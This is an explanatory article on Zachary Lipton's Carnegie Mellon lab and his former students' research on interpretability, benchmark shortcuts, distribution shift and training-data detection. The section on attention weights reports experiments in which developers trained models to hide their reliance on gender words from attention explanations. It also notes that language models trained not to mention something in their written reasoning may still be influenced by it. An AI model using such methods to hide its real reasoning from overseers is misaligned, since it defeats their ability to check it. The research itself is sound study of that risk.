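# Zachary Lipton's ACMI lab and the work of his former students

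## The lab, Lipton's standards and his former students

The Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) lab is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, directed by Zachary Lipton, an associate professor of machine learning. In machine learning, software learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. According to the lab's website, the group studies how to build learning systems that stay reliable when conditions change, how to use them in clinical medicine, how computers process human language, and how machine learning affects society.

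The lab probably dates from 2017 or 2018. Lipton finished his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Chase Lipton*, and by July 2018 his papers gave Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation. The lab's list of papers goes back to 2014, but it includes work from his student years. By early 2023 he had about a dozen doctoral students and several master's students.

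Lipton also served as chief technology officer of Abridge, a medical AI company whose software turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. Healthcare Dive reported in May 2026 that he had moved to a science advisory role there after receiving tenure at Carnegie Mellon, and that San Oo, an engineering executive from the software company Notion, was replacing him. The lab's website and his university profile still list him as chief technology officer.

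### Training data, test data and distribution shift

In *Reliable deep learning in dynamic environments*, an interview for the optics society SPIE, Thomas (2023) asked Lipton whether "approximate" is as close as machine intelligence can get. He replied that, in one sense, all inference from data is approximate. Someone who keeps tossing a coin gets ever closer to its true chance of landing heads without ever knowing it exactly. But the lab's name also has a second meaning. Researchers often train a model on a crude stand-in for the task they care about. They train it to make predictions when they want help with decisions, or they train it in one environment and hope it will work in another. Lipton said his lab looks for these gaps between the problems researchers are solving and the more ambitious ones they would like to believe they are solving.

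Such a gap can arise from the way researchers usually build and test a model. They collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as medical scans with a note of whether each shows a tumor, and split them at random into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the researchers report its accuracy on the test data, which they hold back during training. Because the split is random, the two sets are statistically alike, so a high test score is good evidence of how the model will do on more examples like these, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

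*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a model trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The model might learn to call every orange object a basketball. It would do well on the test photographs, where the orange objects are also basketballs, but it would mistake a pumpkin for one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A hospital may capture images slightly differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or an online store's customers may change their tastes. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Lipton cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, presumably because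 doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, asthma patients would get less of that treatment, and the pattern behind the prediction would disappear.

Lipton told Thomas that without further assumptions, "we are simply out of luck" in solving this problem in general. He thought there was hope with clear assumptions about what has changed and what has stayed the same. His student Saurabh Garg's research on distribution shift depends heavily on which of these assumptions one is willing to make.

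### What "interpretable" means

One popular response to the gap has been to demand models that people can understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper he later expanded for the 2018 version, Lipton (2016) pointed out that researchers kept calling their models "interpretable" without defining the word. He reviewed the literature to see whether they shared an unwritten definition, and concluded that the term was ill-defined and that claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character".

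Lipton's case rests on showing that people want many different things from an interpretable model. They want to trust it, to get clues about causes, to know whether it will carry over to new settings, to give a human decision-maker useful information, or to check that its decisions are fair. Even trust can mean more than one thing. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, then a good enough accuracy score is sufficient and no interpretation is needed. If it means being comfortable about handing over control, then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they also err, but one that fails on cases they find easy may always need a supervisor. Lipton thinks all these demands arise when a test score leaves out something people care about.

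The proposed solutions vary just as much. Some aim at transparency, which Lipton divides into three properties:

- a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time;
- each part of the model has an intuitive meaning;
- the training procedure has known guarantees, such as always reaching a unique solution.

Other solutions are post-hoc explanations, which give people some information about a prediction after it is made but may not clarify how the model works. A common example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions of an image where a change would most affect the model's output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for that exact image, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

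These distinctions undercut a belief that was common at the time, that linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results) are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Nobody can follow a linear model with a huge number of inputs from start to finish. To compete with neural networks, linear models also often need heavily processed inputs that no longer mean much to a reader, while neural networks usually work on fairly raw data that still makes sense. The weights can also mislead, since the weight that connects vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton does, however, grant linear models a clear advantage in the theory of how they train.

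Lipton therefore argues that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a specific definition. They can show transparency directly, but for post-hoc explanations they should state the purpose and give evidence that the explanations serve it. Otherwise developers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton compares this to admissions decisions that officials credit to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is racial or gender bias. His student Danish Pruthi later ran experiments to test whether a model's explanations can mislead in this way.

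*Mythos* mainly shifts the burden of proof onto whoever offers an explanation technique. It contains no experiments and doesn't show that any particular technique fails. Lipton also worries that insisting on models transparent enough for doctors to follow might mean giving up predictive power that would improve care, as a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods.

### Four faults in machine-learning papers

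Two years later Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, widened the complaint to the way the field writes its papers. Jacob Steinhardt was then at Stanford University, and the two wrote the piece for a workshop of debates at a major machine-learning conference. They name four faults:

1. Passing off speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, credits its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without ever saying how to measure that shift, and later authors repeated the story as established fact.
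2. Failing to identify where an improvement came from. Gábor Melis and colleagues found that a series of gains, which researchers had put down to clever new network designs, came from better tuning of the training settings; on equal terms, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 came out on top.
3. "Mathiness", or mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. The paper behind Adam, a popular training algorithm, includes a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the ones the algorithm is for, and the proof turned out to be wrong.
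4. Misusing language. A 2017 paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, although dermatologists must cope with unpredictable circumstances and the program had proved itself only on test data that resembled its training data.

The last fault includes using names that imply a claim, such as "reading comprehension" for the task of predicting answers in a particular dataset. Danqi Chen and colleagues examined one such dataset of news articles and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and that only 2% required several. Divyansh Kaushik, another of Lipton's students, later tested reading benchmarks himself. The fault also includes using what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt give "interpretability" as one example.

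They advise authors to remove the parts of a new method one at a time to see which of them matter (an ablation study), to look closely at the errors, and to check whether the result holds with different settings or datasets. They advise reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A paper with one simple idea and two negative results deserves a better reception than one that combines three ideas for the same gain, but reviewers who prize novelty tend to prefer the second paper.

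The evidence that these are trends is not very strong. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, and they don't count how common each fault is or show whether it is spreading. They concede this, and label as speculation both their claim that the faults are increasing and their account of the causes. They also include examples from their own work. Steinhardt admits to including a theorem that had little to do with the algorithm it accompanied, and Lipton to misusing the term "generative model".

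Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that stricter standards would slow the field down. The 2012 paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some of those techniques later proved unnecessary. Its results were so strong, and its experiments so expensive, that delaying it to run ablations might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that in many cases, meeting their standards takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. That seems right for most papers, though less so for those whose experiments are expensive to repeat.

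### Lipton on hype and extinction

Lipton's view of AI hype follows from these standards. In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt blamed it partly on incentives, because describing algorithms in human terms attracts press coverage and investors, in Lipton's experience, are sometimes drawn to startups whose research has been in the news. In February 2023 he told Thomas that people were taking problems of reliability "dangerously not-seriously", and dismissed saliency maps as "quackery" that does nothing to solve them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton* includes an undated press remark in which he warns that success at prediction can blind people to the fact that "not every problem is a prediction problem." Even so, in the 2023 interview he expected deep learning to keep improving and surprising people. *Troubling Trends* touches only briefly on the warning that AI could cause human extinction.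 It faults an equation in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines more capable than people, for treating "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if a single number could measure each. One can accept that criticism and still think the danger is real, so it is little evidence of how seriously Lipton takes the warning.

### The four students

Pruthi, Kaushik, Garg and Pratyush Maini each worked on part of this agenda. At least three of them had a second adviser, which limits how much credit Lipton can get for their work.

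Pruthi's doctoral research was on the interpretability of deep learning models. According to his website, Lipton and Graham Neubig, who works on natural language processing (how computers handle human language), advised him jointly. He is now an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and his department announced in January 2026 that he had received an award. Lipton's influence is easy to see in the abstract of the 2023 talk *Evaluating Explanations*, where Pruthi observes that researchers have proposed hundreds of techniques for explaining predictions, often without stating what the explanations are for or how to judge them. *Mythos* made much the same complaint seven years earlier.

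Kaushik earned degrees from Carnegie Mellon in 2019 and 2022. *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, from the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, gives the focus of his graduate work as natural language processing and machine learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Divyansh Kaushik* does not name his advisers, but the lab's list of papers includes seven that he and Lipton wrote together between 2018 and 2022, most of them with other co-authors. He then went into policy. Edwards (2024) reported in *Beacon Global Strategies Names Divyansh Kaushik, Ben Schramm to VP Roles* that he was an associate director at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, before he joined Beacon as a vice president in June 2024. Beacon's website still had his page in September 2026. He told the university that his doctorate lets him "parse out signals from noise" when somebody touts a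 new technology.

Garg completed his doctorate in 2024 with the thesis *Robust Machine Learning: Detection, Evaluation and Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. His Mathematics Genealogy Project page lists two advisers, Lipton and the statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan. His current job is less certain. The page for Saurabh Garg in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists Pixtral (2024) and Voxtral (2025), papers on two models from the French company Mistral AI. He is probably the Garg who co-wrote them, but the page mixes up several people with that name, and authorship in 2025 would not establish where he works in late 2026.

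Maini is a "former student" only in a loose sense, since he seems not to have finished his doctorate. He calls himself a PhD candidate on his website, and in August 2026 *Pratyush Maini*, a profile by the scholarship body NS Foundation, still described him as pursuing the degree. He is also a founding member of DatologyAI, a company that works on improving training data. He researches the quality of that data and how to find and reduce a model's memorization of particular examples. His advisers are Lipton and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on making models robust. In 2022 Maini, Garg, Lipton and Kolter published a paper on what can be learned about a dataset from the examples a network forgets, though the author list doesn't show what each adviser contributed.

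## Testing explanations, benchmark scores and AI-written research

A model can earn a high score, or come with a convincing explanation, for reasons other than the ones people assume. Kaushik and Pruthi both looked for such cases by changing or withholding something that ought to matter and checking whether the result changed as it should.

### Reading comprehension without the reading

In a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model must answer questions about passages of text. By 2018 researchers had published hundreds of papers competing for the top scores, but they often didn't report how well a model could do without the passage or without the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured this on five popular benchmarks. To remove the question, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. To remove the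 passage, they swapped in a random one or, where the model had to pick its answer out of the text, scattered the possible answers through gibberish. They then ran recent models on the altered data.

| Benchmark | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (missing names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
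| SQuAD (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 sentences of a story and asks it to choose the word missing from the next sentence from ten options. Random guessing would get 10% right, but a model that wasn't shown the story got 50.6%. When the missing word was a preposition, a different model did slightly better without the story (56.9%) than with it (55.2%). The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 artificial tasks built from templates. On 14 of them, a model that never saw the real question got more than half of the answers right.

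CNN and SQuAD held up better. SQuAD's scores were very low partly because each answer is a stretch of words from the passage, so a model without the real passage has to pick it out of random text. Danqi Chen and colleagues had found that one sentence was usually enough for CNN, a news dataset. The two findings are compatible, since a model needs the question and the article to do well on CNN but may not need much of the article.

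A high question-only score proves that a shortcut exists. A model given both the question and the passage may not take that shortcut, but nobody can credit its score to reading without further evidence. Kaushik and Lipton therefore want anyone who publishes a benchmark to include question-only and passage-only results, and anyone who claims an improvement to repeat those tests. Otherwise a new design might seem better at matching questions to passages when it is only better at guessing from passages. They suspect that publishing incentives discourage this, because reviewers may be more likely to accept a dataset paper that leaves out unflattering comparisons.

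### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to stop models from relying on spurious patterns by fixing the training data. Spurious patterns are features that predict the right answer in a dataset without being a reason for it. In a set of film reviews from IMDb, for example, "horror" tended to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a model could learn to predict a negative review from the film's genre.

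They paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the verdict reversed. The edited review had to make sense and fit the new verdict, with no unnecessary changes. One reviewer had called *Election* a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" with a "deep and realistic view" of its subject. The edited copy still calls it a thriller-drama about the same things, but now it is "thoroughly mind numbing", and "deep" and "realistic" are in sarcastic quotation marks, followed by "(who are they kidding?)". Since "thriller-drama" now appears in both a positive and a negative review, it no longer helps a model tell them apart, while "captivating" and "mind numbing" still do. Training data with these relabeled copies added is called counterfactually augmented data.

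The table gives the accuracy of two models on original and edited reviews that were not in their training data. One is a linear model, and the other is BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
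| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the linear model did about as well as chance on the edited ones, although any reader could see that the verdict had changed. Doubling the number of original reviews hardly helped. Adding edited copies did help, but the model then scored one or two points lower on original reviews than it did with the same amount of ordinary data. BERT had much less trouble with the edited reviews even when trained only on originals, perhaps because the spurious patterns did not hold in all the other text it had learned from.

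The last column probably overstates the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers edited both the test reviews and the training reviews. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the editing leaves traces. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT trained on the mixed set scored higher than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews: 85.1% versus 80.0% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% versus 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% versus 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

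The method worked less well on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit sentence pairs for this task too. BERT got 73.5% of ordinary pairs right after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, and 77.8% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman then trained a relative of BERT on the edited pairs and tested it on pairs from more varied sources (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020). It did no better than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

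The model trained on the edited pairs even did worse on a test that adds the pointless phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link, already present in the original pairs, between negative words and contradiction. The edited set also had only about 70% as many distinct short phrases, since each copy repeats most of its original. If writing a new example takes no longer than editing an old one, they see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

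*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) convincingly explains what goes wrong. If a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, it follows that two children near her are eating something. An editor can make that conclusion false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editors always change the verb, the number appears equally often whether or not the conclusion follows, as "thriller-drama" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it. The same happens to anything else the editors leave unchanged, even if it is good evidence.

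Joshi and He worked this out for a linear model in which each feature's average under one label is the opposite of its average under the other. If editors move every relevant feature to its opposite average, training on the originals and the edited copies gives the irrelevant features a weight of zero, which is ideal. If they move only some of the relevant features, the relevant features they left alone also get a weight of zero. When the edits cover too little of the real evidence, the model can end up worse than one trained without them.

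Their experiments on real sentence pairs fit this. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind, but 67.8% on pairs in which the editor had replaced a word. A model trained on ordinary data scored 75.2% on those replacement pairs. Accuracy on text from other sources rose as the edits became more varied, even though the training set stayed the same size. This may be why film reviews were the more successful case, since reversing a whole review usually takes several kinds of change.

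Researchers now often have language models do the editing. *SALAD* (2025) trains text classifiers on model-written copies that have a new label, together with copies that keep the old one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. A language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect, but the rewrite may accidentally change irrelevant features. The method therefore adds pairs that count as ties, for instance by pairing two answers with an unrelated question, where the qualities that made one of them better no longer matter.

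### Attention weights and the people who read them

Pruthi asked a similar question about explanations. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much each word contributes at a given step. Researchers often displayed them as highlighting, assuming that the brightest words had led to the prediction. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, including Lipton, asked whether a developer could make the highlighting misleading.

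One of their tasks was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender was a strong clue. A network trained in the usual way put about half of its attention on words such as "Ms." and "he", and was right 96.4% of the time. With those words removed, accuracy was 93.3%. The researchers then changed the training so that the network put less than 0.1% of its attention on the gender words, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

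A simpler task shows more clearly that such a network still relies on the words. The labels came from the pronouns in each biography, and a network trained without access to the pronouns got only 63% right. The altered network got 100% right with almost no attention on the pronouns, and it was still right more than 99% of the time when the researchers cut off the remaining attention. This is possible because many networks mix information between neighboring words before they apply attention, so a weight on one word can carry information from the next.

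Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each version of the occupation model. They suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the ordinary highlighting and none with the altered highlighting. They still rated the altered highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary version. Three judges are very few, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the highlighting's ability to mislead doesn't depend on the exact percentage. The manipulation worked less well when the task was to judge the tone of film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, where the smaller networks lost much of their accuracy, though BERT did not.

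*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) defended attention in response to a different paper, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. Jain and Wallace had taken trained models and found other attention weights that led to nearly the same predictions. They concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that these substitute weights were chosen separately for each example and that no trained model had produced them. They also thought the standard was too strict, because attention can provide one explanation even if it isn't the only one.

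Wiegreffe and Pinter backed this up with their own tests. Attention sometimes made little difference. On one set of news articles, forcing the model to weight all words equally lowered its score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights there could not explain much. On other tasks, the weights carried real information. To show this, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple model that processed each word in isolation and used it to identify diabetes patients from hospital notes. It scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights taken from a trained attention model. Weights from a model deliberately trained to differ from that one gave only 0.503, although on a similar task about anemia, such weights did as well as those from the original attention model.

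The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights can be a useful clue for a developer who trained the model in the ordinary way, but the weights are poor evidence for a regulator, who may not know how the developer trained the model or whether the developer wanted the weights to look innocent.

### Scoring an explanation by what it teaches

In a 2020 paper, Pruthi and seven co-authors, including Lipton and Neubig, proposed a way to judge explanations other than by looking at them. They compare it to graduate admissions. An applicant can study past applications and the committee's decisions, and try to predict its future decisions. If the committee had also explained its past decisions, and the explanations were any good, the applicant should predict better.

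In the experiments, the committee is a "teacher" model and the applicant a "student" model. One student learns from the teacher's predictions alone and another from the predictions plus explanations. Both then predict what the teacher will do with new texts, and the value of the explanations is the difference in how often the two students agree with the teacher. Neither student sees explanations during this test, because an explanation could reveal the teacher's answer, for example by highlighting the first word for "positive" and the second for "negative". Such useless highlights would get a perfect score on some earlier measures, but here they didn't reliably help the student and often made it worse.

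The researchers compared seven techniques, each of which highlighted 10% of the words in film reviews. In one set-up with 1,000 training examples, a student without explanations agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time. Attention-based explanations raised this to 93.9%. With LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple model around each example, agreement was 91.3%. Attention ranked first in most set-ups, and second when the student had no attention mechanism of its own. This need not contradict Pruthi's work on misleading attention, because nobody had trained this teacher to mislead.

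The measure's weakness is that it uses machines as students. When Pruthi and co-authors tried a version with 30 people, those shown attention highlights predicted the model's output correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for those shown LIME and 75% for those shown random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, and the results give no evidence that explanations that help a student model also help a person.

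In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore had 173 participants not only guess whether a model would call a hotel review fake, but also edit the review to change the model's verdict. Participants later repeated both tasks without explanations. No type of explanation clearly improved their guesses, even for a linear model, the kind that *Mythos* had argued people wrongly assume is inherently interpretable. In the later editing task, people who had seen no explanations reversed BERT's verdict on 12% of reviews, and those who had seen LIME explanations did so on 8%. People who had seen word weights and a list of telltale words from a simple model trained to imitate BERT reversed its verdict on 32%. People can apparently learn a few useful facts about a model from an explanation without becoming able to predict its verdicts.

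These experiments belong to an earlier period, when researchers mostly studied small models that sorted short texts into categories, but the caution about attention still appears in recent work. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were instructed not to use. It found that attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether or not the model followed it. The paper describes attention weights as a sign of how a model routes information, not as direct evidence of what information it uses.

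Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text for a record of what produced the answer, as they once did with highlighted words. The attention study suggests that if developers train a model not to mention something, the model may stop mentioning it but still be influenced by it. Researchers can look for this by changing a detail in the prompt that should not matter. If the answer changes, they can check whether the written reasoning mentions the detail.

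### Looking for the sources of AI-written research

At the Indian Institute of Science, Pruthi turned to AI-written research. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had asked experts to compare research proposals by a language model with proposals by people, and the experts rated the model's as more novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that the AI-written work was plagiarized and to search for the source.

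The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on language processing from a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten were showcase papers from The AI Scientist, a system by Chris Lu and colleagues that writes whole papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched earlier work point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

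Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose papers were the supposed sources, and they confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the researchers. Five of the 14 showcase documents were among the confirmed cases. One of these five proposed building a "resonance graph" to measure a language model's uncertainty. A 2023 paper had already described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix".

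Si's system did check its proposals against published work, but this removed only about 1% of them. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write disguised versions of 480 real papers. Language models recognized the copying about 89% of the time when given a disguised proposal and its source side by side, but less often when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. Claude then succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals it was given.

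People told to look for plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source paper's authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The final figures include those corrections. More seriously, the experts had no human-written proposals to examine under the same instructions. Some of those would surely have overlapped with earlier work too, so the 24% can't show that the AI systems were less original than people.

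The word "plagiarism" also deserves the scrutiny that Lipton and Steinhardt recommended for loaded terms. Gupta and Pruthi measured close, uncredited overlap, which counts as plagiarism in academic publishing. They also suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but this is speculation about how the overlap arose. Whatever its cause, the overlap is a problem for a reviewer judging whether a proposal is new.

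Both systems date from 2024. AI has since helped to prove major open problems in mathematics, so the study doesn't show what current systems can do. Its method may still be useful, because a correct proof can still take its main idea from someone else's work without credit.

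## Testing models on changed data and after unlearning

Kaushik's edited film reviews tested models on changes people made deliberately. Once a model is in use, its data may also change unintentionally, and often nobody has the correct answers to check the model against. Saurabh Garg studied what one can still work out in that situation. Pratyush Maini studied how to tell from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a particular text, and whether it has really lost what it learned from that text. All these methods depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

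### Estimating how many patients are sick

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients, and no doctor has yet labeled the new X-rays. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use this example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* to ask how many patients really have pneumonia.

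Their answer assumes label shift, which means that the share of sick patients may have changed, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. This is plausible in an epidemic, when more people catch a disease but its symptoms stay the same. If the assumption holds, the model will flag the same fraction of each group as it did in earlier tests.

Say those tests showed that a model flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that it now flags 34% of new patients. If q is the share of new patients who are sick, then

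0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34

and q is 0.14/0.7, or 20%. With more than two diagnoses there is one equation for each, and the hospital solves them together.

The training data must include every diagnosis that occurs among the new patients, and the model's predictions must differ enough between diagnoses for the equations to have a single solution. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. An error of one percentage point in the share of patients flagged changes the estimate by 1.4 points if the flag rates are 90% and 20%, and by 10 points if they are 55% and 45%.

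The estimate can also be badly wrong if sick patients now look different. Suppose a new strain leaves fainter marks on X-rays, and the model flags only 60% of the people who have it. Then 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, and 35% of patients are sick. The hospital would still calculate 20%, because the share flagged is still 34%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the images as well as the flags, by weighting the old X-rays so that sick patients make up the estimated share and then seeing whether the weighted collection resembles the new one.

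The same weights can help correct the model. If 10% of the training patients were sick and 20% of the new ones are, the hospital can retrain it, counting each sick example twice. After submitting their 2018 paper, Lipton and his co-authors learned that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator for screening tests in 1966. Their paper adds error bounds and shows that the approach works with neural networks and images.

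Counting flags discards the difference between a patient with a predicted 51% chance of being sick and one with a 99% chance. In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues published a method that instead uses these probabilities to find the share of sick patients that makes the new data most likely. Other researchers had found that it beat the 2018 method only if they first calibrated the model, so that, for example, about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of being sick really were sick.

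Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explained why in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They proved that with calibrated probabilities, and much the same condition about a single solution, the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grows. In their experiments, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower than that of the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they reduced the probabilities to class predictions, so it came from the finer information in the probabilities and not from the way the method searches. Both papers created label shift artificially, by resampling images so that some classes became more common. This made the assumption true by construction, so the experiments don't show how often it holds in practice.

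### Predicting accuracy without labels

The hospital also wants to know how often its model is right about the new patients. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to estimate this from the model's confidence.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 labeled images correctly. The method finds a confidence threshold that exactly 80 of the 100 images exceed, say 0.7. If only 65 of 100 new, unlabeled images exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 65%. The method only assumes that the share of images above the threshold will still match the model's accuracy on the new data, even if the images above the threshold aren't the ones the model gets right.

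This worked well on many kinds of shift. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, Garg and his co-authors tested natural shifts such as a new collection of pictures. The estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. On Amazon product reviews sorted by a small language model, the errors were 1.6 and 2.3 points.

The method did much worse when familiar classes included kinds of things missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. Its estimates were off by an average of 11.4 points in one such test with animals and 18.3 in one with objects. The best earlier methods were off by 23.5 and 29.3 points, but an estimate that is off by 18 points is not much help in deciding whether to rely on a model.

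Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every shift, because the same unlabeled data may be compatible with different accuracies. The hospital example shows how. Suppose 10% of the training patients were sick, the model flags 90% of sick and 20% of healthy patients as before, and the flag is all that anyone can observe. The model then flags 27% of the training patients, and a third of those are sick. Now it flags 34% of new patients. There are at least two explanations:

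- Under label shift, 20% of the new patients are sick, and the model is right about 82% of them.
- Under covariate shift, the new patients differ in how often they show the signs that trigger a flag, but a flag means what it always did, so a third of flagged patients are still sick. In that case only about 12% of the new patients are sick, and the model is right about 76% of them.

Nothing in the flags favors one explanation over the other. The hospital needs outside knowledge, for example that there is an epidemic.

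The confidence threshold also relies on an assumption, though one that is harder to state. Garg and his co-authors proved that the method estimates accuracy correctly in a toy problem where only the strength of a spurious pattern changes. If the genuine evidence also shifts, so that clear-cut cases become rarer, the method overestimates accuracy.

### Finding out whether a model trained on a text

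Distribution shift can also mislead researchers when they test whether a text was in a model's training data. These tests, called membership inference, usually rely on a language model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it has trained on. One popular version, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least probable words in a passage, because common phrases are easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on them.

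The test's inventors tried it on Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the models had trained on, and later ones, which the models could not have seen. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) noticed that the two groups also differ in subject and style. They scored the test by how often it ranks a random training text above a random other text, so guessing scores 0.5. On the original comparison, the test scored about 0.7. When they compared training articles with a random sample of Wikipedia text that the models' developers had held back from training, the score fell to about 0.5.

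They then replaced the older articles with held-back text from the same period. The models had trained on neither group, so a valid test should have found no difference between them. But the score was again about 0.7, because the test was detecting the age of the text. Michael Duan and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

Maini's alternative is dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once, because a signal too weak to settle one passage may be clear across a thousand. It works as follows:

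1. An author supplies published texts that a company may have used, and comparable private texts that it can't have used, such as unpublished drafts.
2. A trusted third party with access to the model computes 52 membership scores for every text.
3. On half of the texts, a linear model learns which combination of scores best separates the published texts from the private ones.
4. On the other half, a statistical test checks whether that combination still separates them.

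If the model never trained on the published texts, the test should find no difference between them and the held-back texts. Maini and his co-authors tried the test on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. With 1,000 texts of each kind, it correctly detected all 20 parts of the training data at a threshold of p < 0.1, and many p-values were far smaller. It gave no false positives when they compared two sets of held-back text. For more than half of the 20 parts, about 100 texts were enough.

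The test is valid only if a model trained on neither the published nor the private texts would assign them similar probabilities. Random samples of the same data meet this condition, but an author's rejected drafts may not, since editing changes the style. The test could then detect the difference in style rather than whether the model trained on the published texts, the same problem Maini and his co-authors found in membership inference. The test also requires the probabilities a model gives to a text, which companies often don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids the need for these probabilities by training the model further on part of the disputed data and measuring how much its output changes.

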